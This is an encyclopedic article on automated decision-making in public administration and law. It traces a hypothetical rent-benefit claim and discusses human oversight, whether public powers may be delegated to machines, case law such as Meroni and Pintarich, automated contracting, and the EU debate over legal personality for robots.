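# Robotic decision-making in law and public administration, and the limits of machine autonomy

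## What it means for a machine to make a legal decision

A legal decision, such as a fine, permit, pension or judgment, changes what a person may do, must do or will receive. Automated decision-making means reaching a decision about a person by technical means, with or without human involvement. Welfare agencies, tax offices, banks and employers all do this, often without artificial intelligence. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks how the European Union's own institutions handle personal data, applies the term to programs that follow predefined rules as well as to systems that learn.

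A decision is solely automated if no person meaningfully weighs the outcome before it takes effect. If a person considers the system's output and then decides for themselves, the system provides decision support. Lawyers and officials disagree about whether a body with a legal power to decide may delegate it to a machine, what limits apply if it may, and whether, even if the law allows delegation, AI should remain a tool that people work with and never decide in their place.

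### One claim, from form to appeal

Suppose a statute entitles any tenant whose income in the previous month was under €1,400 to €200 a month towards rent. It also lets the benefits office pay tenants over the limit in cases of exceptional hardship. Ana, a tenant, earns €1,150 a month. In March her employer also paid her €300 in back pay, so when she claims in April, the payroll register shows €1,450 for March.

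The office starts with data from the register and from Ana's form, on which she gives her usual pay. A clerk who compared them would notice the €300 gap and ask her about it. Without the clerk, the office uses the €1,450 figure, which is accurate as a record. The EDPS discusses a nearly identical case. It says a welfare system should flag income records that conflict with declared income, alert a person and, where necessary, hand the claim over. It adds that nobody should expect this handover unless the designers have built it in.

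The program then applies a rule, such as comparing €1,450 with €1,400, or uses a statistical model to calculate a score, such as an estimated probability of 0.74 that the claim contains an error. Long before Ana applied, a programmer had to decide whether "income in the previous month" meant money paid in that month or money earned for it. The programmer chose money paid, which settled Ana's claim and every other claim like it. A clerk who misreads a statute gets some claims wrong, but a program with the same misreading gets all of them wrong. Because the program makes the same mistake each time, the error is easier to find once somebody looks.

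The statute fixes the €1,400 limit, so nobody in the office can change it, but it doesn't set the score at which a claim becomes suspect. Somebody chose a threshold of 0.70, perhaps because the office had enough inspectors for the claims above it, and Ana's claim scored higher. A person at this stage can read the claims that score close to the threshold, or change the threshold if too many honest claimants are flagged. If nobody does, the office will go on using 0.70 for years, even if it was based on a guess about staffing.

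Most of the legal argument concerns the outcome. An officer may decide the claim with the program's result on screen, have to confirm a refusal the program has prepared, have a day to cancel it, or never see it. Without an officer, the hardship clause goes unconsidered unless someone has programmed a test for hardship.

An officer could then write in the notice that the arrears pushed Ana over the limit, that she may ask for a hardship payment, and that she could claim again in May, when the register will show €1,150 for April. A template prints "income above limit". Ana loses €200 either way, but she learns what she can do next only from the officer's letter.

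On appeal, another officer reviews the refusal, and after that a court does. If the office handles appeals by running the same program over the same register, it will get €1,450 again, and Ana's appeal will only repeat the first decision. Appeal is the last stage where a person can catch an earlier mistake, so removing people here does more harm than it seems to.

No office could have enough careful staff to cover each of these points for every claim. EDPS (2026), in a checklist on human intervention, recommends formal, fail-safe oversight for processing likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts that lower-risk uses may justify lighter oversight.

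### Written rules and learned models

Ana's income test and her error score are different kinds of software. Programmers wrote the rules of the income test, and anyone who can read the code can find the line that led to her refusal. To make the error score, developers ran an algorithm on several years of old claims, each of which an inspector had marked as correct or incorrect, and the algorithm found which features went with which mark. This is supervised learning, the same method a spam filter uses to learn from labelled emails. To find out why Ana scored 0.74, one has to examine the old claims, including which ones inspectors chose to check. If they used to concentrate on people with irregular pay, and so found more errors there, irregular pay may now raise the score.

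The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, depends on this difference. It covers only systems that infer from their input how to generate an output, such as a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) gives the details. A model that stops learning once installed still counts, because the definition does not require learning during use. Expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge that human specialists have encoded, can also count, so the definition does not simply exclude rules and include learning. A reasoning engine that applies a large body of hand-coded benefit law might well be an AI system.

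A program that compares €1,450 with €1,400 is almost certainly not artificial intelligence, but it is still automated decision-making. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions, and the regulation has no exception for simple programs.

### Bound and discretionary decisions

The law also distinguishes between bound and discretionary decisions, whether or not computers are involved. A decision is bound when the law fixes its content once the facts are known, as with the rule that the office must pay below the €1,400 threshold. A decision is discretionary when the law leaves the authority a choice between outcomes, as the hardship clause does.

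Bound decisions, where the law leaves little discretion, are the usual candidates for automation. Patroni Griffi (2018), in *La decisione robotica e il giudice amministrativo*, saw the clearest advantages in serial or standardised procedures of this kind. He was then deputy president of the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. His examples were the posting of teachers to schools, welfare payments based on preset criteria, and speeding fines where a machine detects the offence, works out the penalty and draws up the document. He thought such administrative decisions could clearly be automated, with precautions.

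Written rules and learned models can each be used in both bound and discretionary decisions. The office could write a rule that hardship means rent above half of income. That would apply ordinary code to a discretionary power and move the choice from the caseworker to whoever wrote the rule. A model might estimate a missing income figure in a decision that the law binds completely. A bound decision follows "once the facts are known", but the facts may need interpreting first. Ana and the office agree on every euro that she received and would still disagree about whether the arrears belong to March, which the office has to settle before it can start the arithmetic.

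Courts also differ from offices in the kind of decision they make. Patroni Griffi separates deciding what to do from deciding what somebody ought to have done. The caseworker decides whether to make a hardship payment, while a judge who hears Ana's appeal assesses the decision the caseworker has already made. A machine that can do the caseworker's job therefore may not be able to do the judge's.

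### Gates and switches

People describe the officer at the outcome stage as a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", and use both phrases loosely. "In the loop" can refer to someone who labels training examples or to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes sorting these cases by cause and effect, considering only the period when the system is operating.

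They define a person as "in the loop" of a decision process if the process cannot effectively produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is "on the loop" if the process produces decisions by default, but that person can prevent, modify or override a decision, or change the process itself. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

One test is what happens to Ana's refusal when the officer goes home. If it waits in a queue until the officer returns and confirms it, the officer's approval is required. If it goes out at midnight because nobody cancelled it, the officer only had the power to stop it. The scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 puts these arrangements at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the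 action. Baum and Laux object that the scale treats the move between these levels as just another increase in machine authority, even though it changes the kind of role the person has.

A mandatory sign-off is a gate even when it becomes routine, so an officer who confirms 300 refusals a day without opening a file is in the loop. Baum and Laux intend that term as a description, not as praise. Because the officer weighs nothing, the refusals are still solely automated decisions in the sense given earlier. The EDPS similarly advises that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the body using it should treat the system as if it operated autonomously.

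Switches differ in timing. Baum and Laux call an officer synchronous if she watches refusals come up and can stop one before it takes effect. An officer who reads the log every Friday is asynchronous. She can get the program corrected for later claimants, but she is too late to stop Ana's refusal. If the office holds its letters until the Friday review is over, she is synchronous again, only slow. In the third mode, anticipatory, a supervisor might decide in advance that the program may never refuse a claim where the form and the register disagree, see how that works, and revise the rule. The supervisor must be able to revise it, because a choice that nobody can revisit while the system is in use is just design. The programmer's reading of "income" may have been a choice of that kind.

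One officer can hold several of these positions. Ana's caseworker could be a gate for hardship payments, which the program never makes alone, and a switch for the income test. So whether there is a human in the loop depends on which decision is meant.

The position also leaves open how independent the officer's judgement is. Baum and Laux call an arrangement "complementary" if the person could have reached the same judgement by other means, and "hybrid" if the judgement depends on how the system represents things. An officer who reads Ana's payslips and then looks at the score of 0.74 is working in a complementary arrangement. The arrangement moves towards a hybrid one if, after years of working with the scores, the officer finds irregular pay suspicious on sight. Baum and Laux describe the same shift in a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care. A person who has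 shifted in this way can still overrule the system but is less likely to notice what it misses.

Baum and Laux conclude that GDPR Article 22 most naturally reads as requiring a gate, while Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, calls for a switch that someone is able and prepared to use. They think a good switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate.

### Where the phrase "robotic decision" comes from

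Italian lawyers often call a machine's legal decision a *decisione robotica*, or robotic decision. The phrase goes back to a conference held in Rome on 5 July 2018 under the patronage of the Accademia dei Lincei, Italy's national academy, and to the resulting volume, *Decisione robotica* (edited by Alessandra Carleo, 2019). The conference programme, Seminari Leibniz's *Decisione robotica* (2018), lists a talk on autonomous machines and robots, another on the constitutional limits of robotic judging, and round tables on judicial and on contractual decisions. The jurist Natalino Irti chaired the morning session, and his opening address became the essay "Il tessitore di Goethe" ("Goethe's weaver") in Carleo's volume.

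Hardly any of the literature concerns physical robots. Imbruglia (2020) uses "robot", "algorithm" and "intelligent machines" interchangeably, and notes that other writers often remark on the unsettled vocabulary. The term "robot" covers a physical robot, a speed camera connected to a program that issues fines, and the software that refused Ana. In his introduction to *Automatisierung von juristischen Entscheidungen*, edited by Fargnoli (2024), Fabio Addis quotes a definition from Gregorio Gitti, who spoke at the conference. Gitti defines a robotic or automated decision as a choice that a machine determines from data about the world, using a model of how the things observed relate to each other, to pursue an objective that somebody set beforehand. This definition fits Ana's error score rather well, but fits the income test less closely because that test has no objective beyond applying the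 limit.

According to Addis, Irti argued that a decision entrusted to a robot is still a human decision and belongs to human history like any other, so it is neither a miracle nor a catastrophe. Trezza (2025), in *I.A.P.A.P.U*, holds instead that the path to a decision must itself be human, and that a machine may take over some phases of it but never the whole. They disagree about whether choosing a rule in advance counts as deciding the cases that later fall under it. If it does, people decided Ana's claim when they wrote the program; otherwise, nobody has decided it yet.

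### The European bodies

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and issues guidance on them. The European Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council of the European Union, made up of national ministers, jointly adopt most EU laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act. The Court of Justice of the European Union gives the final interpretation of those laws, as the Commission acknowledges in its non-binding AI guidelines. The European Data Protection Board, which consists of the national data-protection authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), issues guidelines so that the GDPR is applied consistently. The EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions and publishes technical papers, including one on human oversight that expressly offers no legal interpretation. The European Economic and Social Committee, whose members come from employers' groups, trade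 unions and other civil-society organisations, gives advisory opinions.

The Council of Europe is separate from the EU, despite its name. It has 46 member states, many of them outside the EU. The European Convention on Human Rights is one of its treaties, and its court in Strasbourg applies the convention.

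## Whether a public power can be delegated to a machine

The statute in Ana's case gives the benefits office the power to decide her rent claim. The office must therefore decide the claim itself, and may not pass it to a debt-collection firm, or even to another department, unless a law allows it. Most legal systems have a version of this rule. Common lawyers call it *delegatus non potest delegare*, meaning that someone who holds a delegated power may not delegate it again.

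Langer (2024), in *Decision-making power and responsibility in an automated administration*, argues that government must answer for decisions about people's rights, courts must be able to review them, and the people affected must be able to contest them. For example, the legislature chose the benefits office, funds it and can summon its director when things go wrong. A court reviewing the office's refusal of a benefit compares the office's reasons with the statute, which is pointless if the real reasons are somebody else's. The applicant must also be able to write to someone who can change the result.

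The rule against delegation has never stopped authorities from getting help. An office may ask a doctor whether a claimant can work, and may use a calculator to add up her income. But if the staff have followed the doctor in every case for ten years, the doctor is in practice deciding the claims, even if the staff sign the notices.

Using a program can be unlawful even when no power is delegated to it, because the common law also forbids an authority to fetter its discretion. An authority may follow a policy so long as it stays willing to hear the case for an exception. An authority that relies on a program with no route to an exception doesn't meet that condition. Suppose the office's own staff program the hardship clause so that only rent above half of income counts. The staff still hold the power, but they no longer consider hardship that takes another form.

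### An instrument or a new power

In her book *Lo Stato digitale* ("The digital state"), the Italian administrative lawyer Luisa Torchia says one must first settle whether an algorithmic decision only changes the tools an authority uses or amounts to the exercise of a new power. Only then can one ask whether the authority needs a law to automate its decisions.

If software is a tool, an authority with the power to decide claims may choose to decide them with a program, just as it may use card indexes, and needs at most a general provision about computers. The decision remains the authority's own, since its name is on the notice and it defends any refusal in court. Some Italian writers add that because authorities may organise their own offices, they can introduce a program by an internal act, much as they could create a new department, provided a statute covers the core of the power. Torchia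 reports that this view has the wider following in the EU's member states. The Italian courts share it, although they expect the authority to justify its choice of the particular program.

Civitarese Matteucci (2019), in *Umano troppo umano. Decisioni amministrative automatizzate e principio di legalità*, argues that automation creates a new power, so each use needs its own legislation. He calls this requirement "second-degree legality". For example, one provision would give an office the power to pay rent support, and another would specifically allow a machine to exercise that power. A general clause in favour of digital government would not be enough. He accepts that online forms and electronic files are matters of organisation, but holds that automated decision-making is different and should have a clear mandate from lawmakers. He also hopes this will end what he calls a "sterile dispute"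 between humanity and robotics.

In practice, the two views differ over who has to be persuaded. Under the first view, a head of office with a budget can automate the decision on Ana's claim next month. Under the second, a minister has to introduce a bill, and someone in committee may ask what happens to people with back pay.

The tool view fits the income test best, because the legislature set the €1,400 limit and the program does the subtraction. A programmer also had to decide what "income in the previous month" means, but staff would otherwise have settled that in a manual, and nobody thinks a manual needs its own statute. Ana's error score is harder to call a tool, because if irregular pay counts against her, neither the legislature nor anyone in the office chose that criterion. Civitarese Matteucci's requirement seems excessive for the income test but about right for the score.

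### Cyber-delegation and the Meroni test

EU lawyers call the second view "cyber-delegation". Hofmann (2021), in *An Introduction to Automated Decision-Making (ADM) and Cyber-Delegation*, uses the term for the delegation of decision-making powers to an automated system, which he treats as a matter of degree. Most systems today cover one or two phases of a procedure, such as picking cases to investigate, and the more phases software takes over, the closer an authority comes to delegating. Hubková (2024), in *EU administrative decision-making delegated to machines*, traces the term to the American jurist Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who used it in 2017. The term is partly a metaphor because, as she notes, the systems receive no real "power" to decide, although officials trust them for results that can form the core of the decision.

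Hofmann's reason for keeping it concerns rule-making. Public decisions normally descend in steps, from the constitution or treaties to legislation, then to executive rules, then to the single case. Software enters at the third step, where it replaces or supplements executive rules. "Income means money paid in the month" is a rule for every tenant in the country. If a ministry had issued it as a regulation, Ana could have read it, and a claimant could have challenged the regulation as well as the decision in her case. A claimant cannot challenge code this way in the EU courts, because a program is not in itself an act of an EU institution. They can challenge only the individual decision it produces.

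Hofmann argues that if this is delegation, the law on delegating powers should apply. In the EU, that law starts with *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment of the Court of Justice. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, the forerunner of today's Commission, ran a scheme to even out the price of imported scrap iron and left much of its operation to two bodies set up under Belgian private law. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, disputed the charge these bodies had calculated for it, and the Court annulled the High Authority's decision to collect the money.

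The Court allowed delegation within limits. An institution cannot delegate a power it lacks, or exempt the recipient from duties that would bind the institution itself, such as giving reasons. It must delegate expressly and continue to supervise. It may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it can check against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion, because that would also transfer responsibility for policy. The Court based this on the balance of powers between the institutions, and Luiss Open's *The erosion of a pillar doctrine of EU law* (2020) describes the doctrine as a bar on constitutional bodies abdicating their public function. In 2014 the Court applied it fairly generously, upholding the power of the EU's securities regulator to restrict short selling in an emergency because the legislation attached conditions to that power.

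Ana's income test would easily pass *Meroni*. An open-ended hardship power would fail, though one with criteria in the statute might pass. The error score is harder to judge because its criteria exist only as weights that an algorithm derived from old files. An official who wants to check a result against objective criteria must first find out what they were. Hofmann says that systems people cannot readily review worsen an old problem of delegation, in which the body receiving a power knows more than the body that gave it.

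The Court of Justice has since addressed learning systems directly, in a 2022 judgment on Belgium's use of airline passenger data. It held that a law requiring "pre-determined criteria" rules out systems that change their own criteria, or the weights on them, without human intervention or review. Some of that may be an aside, and it doesn't ban machine learning as such. A model that stops learning before installation arguably complies because its criteria no longer change, though it is unclear whether criteria that nobody knew beforehand count as pre-determined. The same year, in Poland's challenge to the EU's copyright directive, the Court said that legislation limiting a fundamental right must contain clear and precise rules, especially where the interference comes from an automated process. This brings EU law close to second-degree legality, but only where a Charter right is limited, because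 the argument relies on Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires any such limit to have a basis in law.

The comparison with *Meroni* is imperfect because the Belgian bodies were legal persons with members and interests of their own, and they took over work that the treaty had given to the High Authority. A program running inside the Commission takes no powers from the Parliament or the Council, so it hardly affects the balance between institutions. *Meroni* is therefore useful for deciding what to ask about a program, but it is a weaker ground for forbidding one.

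### Power that passes to the supplier

*Meroni* fits much better when a private company writes the software. Langer distinguishes delegation to algorithms in automated administration from delegation to the firms that develop them. The second is delegation in the literal sense, because a firm is a legal person. Its engineers decide what counts as a match or a suspicious claim, and it has a commercial interest in the product.

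The EU agency eu-LISA, which runs the Union's large border and police databases, sets technical specifications for its biometric matching systems and tests them, but private contractors develop them. Research by the Spanish jurist Oriol Mir found that the agency would have no access to the data on which the contractor trained the matching algorithms for the new Entry/Exit System. The agency could therefore measure how often the system went wrong but could not check the training data for bias.

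No law transfers any power to the supplier in such a case. The authority remains formally responsible, and the supplier's staff may never have thought of themselves as making policy. Suppose Ana's office had bought its error score from a supplier, and an update in June gave irregular pay more weight. Thousands of claimants would move across the 0.70 threshold, and the office would learn of the change only if the release notes mentioned it. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, argue that the legal basis for an AI system must specify in detail beforehand how the system works, whether the authority builds it or buys it. When the authority buys the system, the contract matters nearly as much as the statute, because the authority can't meet the statute's requirements without the right to inspect the model and approve changes.

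### Ministers, officials and computers

The common law approached this question through cases about ministers. British and Australian statutes often give a power to "the Secretary of State" or "the Minister", who could not read every file. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory, arguing that a civil servant had made the decision instead of the Commissioners who held the power. The English Court of Appeal rejected the challenge. Lord Greene, the presiding judge, held that when a responsible official acts under a minister's authority, the official's decision is legally the minister's own. The power isn't transferred, so the rule against delegation doesn't apply.

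Lord Greene gave two reasons for letting officials exercise a minister's powers: a department could not function otherwise, and the minister answers to Parliament for the officials, including for the mistake of giving an important matter to someone too junior. Both reasons can be stretched to cover a program. Ministers certainly can't handle the volume of claims themselves, and a minister can answer for a bad choice of software about as well as for a bad choice of clerk. But Lord Greene spoke of responsible officials, and a program is not one. A clerk can notice that a claimant's March pay looks odd and take the file to a superior, and the department can discipline a clerk who doesn't bother.

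Legislators in the UK and Australia have settled the point by statute. Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 allows an officer, or a computer "for whose operation such an officer is responsible", to make the Secretary of State's benefit decisions. The separate mention of computers suggests that Parliament did not think *Carltona* already covered them. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act 1958 allows the Minister to arrange for computer programs under the Minister's control to make decisions. It then deems those decisions to be the Minister's, which means the law treats them as the Minister's whether or not they are.

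Deeming settles whose act a decision is. An applicant whom a program refuses knows whom to sue, and the Minister can't reply that nobody decided. But it does much less to serve the purposes of the rule against delegation. A provision like section 495A would make Ana's refusal the act of a named office-holder without giving that person, or anyone else, a reason to look at her payslips. The UK version does a little more, because an identifiable officer must be responsible for running the computer, but running it doesn't involve reading her claim.

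### Pintarich and the mental process

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a power that the tax legislation gives to "the Commissioner". Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late and owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive all the interest. An officer in Hobart, Mr Celantano, took the file and talked to both men by telephone. He then typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system generated a letter, which he never read, and sent it from another location. The letter, dated 8 December 2014, said the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. This was about A$17,000 more than the tax alone.

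Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on the last day. The tax office later told him that it had issued the letter in error, and in 2016 it waived only a very small part of the interest. He argued that the letter was already a decision on the matter, so the office had no power to make another. Celantano testified that he had made no decision about the interest. He had wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much.

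Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with Pintarich about what the letter meant but still found against him. They held that a decision to waive the interest required someone with the power to waive it to reach a conclusion in their own mind and express it through some outward act. The letter was not enough because no such person had reached a conclusion. The justices took the test from a 1999 refugee case in which the tribunal member had plainly made up his mind, and the dispute was over whether he had finished deciding when late submissions arrived.

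Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the test described how people usually decide, and might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past" now that departments rely on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. Kerr reasoned that if Celantano had dictated a letter and signed the typist's garbled version unread, nobody would doubt that he had made a decision, and that the template was no different. He also objected that an authority should not be able to disown its own letter, which the bank had relied on to lend money, by pointing to what one of its officers had been thinking.

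On 17 October 2018 the High Court declined to hear an appeal because it had insufficient prospects of success (The Tax Institute, 2018), so the majority's test stands. The majority did not rule on a system that decides alone. The case concerned a letter that a person had initiated, and a power that could be exercised only if someone was satisfied of certain things. The majority also accepted that their test might not suit every issue. Hubková cites the case for a broader proposition, that a computer-generated letter is not an administrative decision at all.

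If courts did extend the test to such systems, the results would be odd. A program's refusal of Ana's claim would not be a decision, so her claim would still be pending and she might have nothing to appeal against. An approval would not be a decision either, so the office could ask for its €200 back. Kerr's approach avoids this and protects people who rely on what an authority sends them. The drawback is that the authority is bound by its software's mistakes until it corrects them by the proper route, but this seems fair, since the authority chose the software.

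### What Australia has done since

Australia has no general statute on whether a public power can be delegated to a machine. Parliament still authorises computer decisions one statute at a time, as Justice Kerr noted it had done for the registration of business names. The federal information commissioner's review, *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, covers 23 agencies with such authority, in fields that include migration, biosecurity and aged care.

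This practice is now firmly established in the drafting rules. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises officials who commission federal bills, a system that itself makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express legislative authority. That is close to what Civitarese Matteucci wants, although the guidance does not bind courts. The Office explains that Senate committees then examine each provision. They ask whether it would let the system make discretionary or evaluative decisions, and whether the system might fetter a discretion by applying fixed criteria where the merits of the case should count.

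A general framework is still at the proposal stage. In 2023 the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, recommended that the government consider one, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* records a consultation on how to carry that out. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing rules for federal agencies, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported. On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent member, introduced her own bill. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) summarises it as regulating automation that other laws authorise, creating no new power to automate, and generally keeping discretionary judgements away from machines. The government was unlikely to support the bill and was still consulting on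 its own version, according to a report on the site of Kate Chaney MP (2026). Parliament did amend the Privacy Act in 2024, so that from 10 December 2026 organisations must disclose in their privacy policies when they use computer programs for decisions that significantly affect people. The amendment does not set rules for when an agency may use automation.

### The American argument that delegation is no obstacle

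The US Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress. The courts let Congress give rule-making power to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. They apply the test loosely. The Supreme Court has accepted "the public interest" as a principle, and it last struck down a grant of power to an agency on this ground in 1935.

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that machine learning fits comfortably within this doctrine. Someone must specify mathematically what an algorithm should maximise or minimise before it can learn, and a goal in that form is more definite than most of what Congress writes. Courts are stricter about delegation to private parties. In 1936 the Supreme Court refused to let a majority of coal producers fix wages and hours for their competitors, largely because the producers had interests of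 their own. Coglianese and Lehr responded that an algorithm has no business to favour and resembles a measuring instrument, which an official chooses and reads.

The argument works well against the view that the Constitution forbids the technology outright, but it is less convincing as a demonstration that officials remain in charge. A goal can be exact and still be wrong. A system could be told to minimise overpaid euros, for example, when the purpose of Ana's statute is to help tenants pay rent. Someone must also decide how many honest claimants it is worth flagging to catch one false claim. Coglianese and Lehr expect officials to make that choice. If the agency just uses the vendor's default setting, nobody with public authority has made it, and the vendor has its own business interests.

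Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron raise a different objection in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). They argue that Congress gives agencies power because they have expertise and can adapt to circumstances. An agency that hands its judgement to a system its staff don't understand undermines the reason for giving it that power, even if every court would uphold the arrangement. Cuéllar had a related worry about what happens to deliberation inside an agency once officials rely on programs for their conclusions. Neither objection really disputes Coglianese and Lehr's reading of the cases, but both suggest that the doctrine is too permissive.

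In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), opponents of a telecommunications subsidy complained that the Federal Communications Commission had let a private company set the sums. The company projects how much money the fund will need, and its figures count as approved if the Commission takes no action within 14 days. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three, because the Commission kept the final say, or what Baum and Laux call a switch. An agency that let a program decide but kept a power to step in would have a fair argument that it had delegated nothing, at least if its officials could understand the program's output as well as the Commission can understand a budget forecast.

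## Whether a robot can be a legal agent or bear responsibility

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and owe duties which a court will enforce. Human beings have this status, called legal personality, from birth and are natural persons. Companies, universities and states are juridical persons, which have it because the law grants it. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, adds temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the whole ecosystem of Ecuador. He has little doubt that a state could grant AI systems legal personality, but he doubts that it should. Legal persons don't all have the same rights. A company can own land and sue its debtors, for example, but it can't marry or vote.

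In law, an agent is a person who acts for another, the principal, and whose actions bind the principal. If a restaurant sends a buyer to the fish market, the restaurant must pay for what she buys. The buyer has duties too, and the fishmonger can sue her if she claims authority she doesn't have. Computer scientists also call a program that pursues goals an "agent", but their use of the word doesn't imply any duties.

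Under Roman law, a slave had no legal personality but could bind his owner by contract. If he traded with a fund that the owner had set aside for him, the *peculium*, creditors could generally recover from the owner only up to the value of that fund. By the same reasoning, software could in principle bind people by contract without being a legal person.

A delegate in the full sense must also be able to hold a power, owe duties and appear in court, as the Belgian bodies in *Meroni* could. The program that refused Ana's rent claim can do none of these things. A judge can't order it to reconsider, and it has no money to pay her. It also can't be legally at fault, because fault means falling short of a duty, and it owes none. If its refusal harms her, she needs a person or an organisation to hold responsible, and under the rules that attribute official acts, that is the benefits office.

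### Contracts that software makes

This problem arose earlier in private law. Suppose a wholesaler's stock program orders 400 cases of tomatoes overnight and a supplier's program accepts. Contracts traditionally rest on two parties expressing their will, but neither the wholesaler nor the supplier knew about this order when it was placed and accepted.

The current international text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024. A model law binds nobody until a state enacts it. The guide published with it (UNCITRAL, 2025) describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". The drafters therefore avoided the word "autonomous", and they referred to a system's "actions" because "decisions" would have suggested a will.

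Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce the tomato contract merely because no human reviewed it. Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing such orders, that procedure applies. Otherwise the order is attributed "to the person who uses the system for that purpose", which the guide explains as the person with the strongest link to the action. A court can ask who deployed the system, controlled its settings and benefited. The wholesaler need not have known about this particular order. Ordinary agency law still applies, so the user may be buying on somebody else's behalf.

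If the program orders 40,000 cases by mistake, the order is still the wholesaler's, because under Article 7 a user cannot disown a result for being unexpected. But the wholesaler may not have to pay. Under Article 8, which states may leave out, the supplier cannot rely on the order if the wholesaler could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the wholesaler didn't expect it. A supplier who has delivered 400 cases a week for years would probably be unable to rely on the order.

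A party's knowledge is harder to determine when its program did the dealing. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore led a trading program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades the next day. The Singapore Court of Appeal considered what the programmer knew, mainly when he wrote the program, and the majority found no knowledge of the mistake that would undo the contracts. Lord Mance dissented, and would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on seeing the trades. The *Pintarich* court also looked for a mental process in a person, the officer who generated the letter, rather than in the software. UNCITRAL's working group considered a rule on state of mind based on a system's design and the circumstances of its use, then left the matter to judges.

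Chesterman also thinks contracts are a poor reason to create new legal persons. Trading algorithms have traded with one another on behalf of ordinary firms for years, and he thinks existing law can handle the algorithms' mistakes.

### Electronic persons, 2017 to 2020

In its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose legislation on robots and liability. Parliament reasoned in the recitals that the more autonomous robots become, "the less they can be considered to be simple tools" of a maker, owner or user, and that if a robot took its own decisions, the traditional rules might not identify anyone who had to pay.

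Paragraph 59 of Parliament's resolution listed solutions for the Commission to explore, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and limited liability for manufacturers, owners and users who paid into such a fund. The last was a special legal status "in the long run", under which the most sophisticated robots might have "the status of electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". In the same resolution, Parliament accepted that, for the present, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". Its description of a smart robot also required at least minor physical support, which seems to exclude most of the software in this field, including Ana's program.

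The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) objected to legal personality for robots on 31 May 2017, in its opinion *Artificial Intelligence* (2017). It explained in a later position paper, EESC (2019), that personality would "hollow out the preventive remedial effect of liability law". People who build or use a machine take care partly because they will have to pay if it does damage. The Committee expected them to take less care if the machine paid, which economists call moral hazard. Catelijne Muller, who led the Committee's work on AI, also thought criminal liability for machines absurd. Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* quotes her as saying, "There will always be a natural person to pursue".

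In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter to the Commission. Euronews (2018) reported that more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics had signed it by April, and RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) counted 257 signatories by 8 June. The signatories called the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". According to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*, they objected partly on technical grounds, because they thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and had only a superficial grasp of how unpredictable they were.

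The legal part considered possible models for a robot's status. Under the natural person model, the robot would acquire human rights, such as dignity, pay and citizenship, and Gizmodo Australia quotes the signatories as saying that this would conflict with the EU Charter and the European Convention on Human Rights. Under the company model, people would have to represent and direct the robot. The first objection is the weaker one, because a legislature can give an entity duties and a bank account without giving it dignity. The second is stronger because a company's directors read its post, instruct its lawyers and settle its claims. Somebody would have to do the same for the robot, and that person would be an obvious candidate for the liability in the first place.

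Some also doubted whether the EU could create such persons. At a seminar in Utrecht that May, described on RENFORCE Blog, Sybe de Vries said the EU might one day rely on its power to harmonise laws for the internal market, but that it would be difficult to create a wholly new civil-law regime on that basis. The Commission's expert group on liability then concluded that legal personality for robots was unnecessary, according to Agence Europe's *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments' regarding liability*.

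The European Parliament changed its position on 20 October 2020, when it adopted *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The resolution states that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems", and its annex proposes that any reform start by clarifying that they have "neither legal personality nor human conscience".

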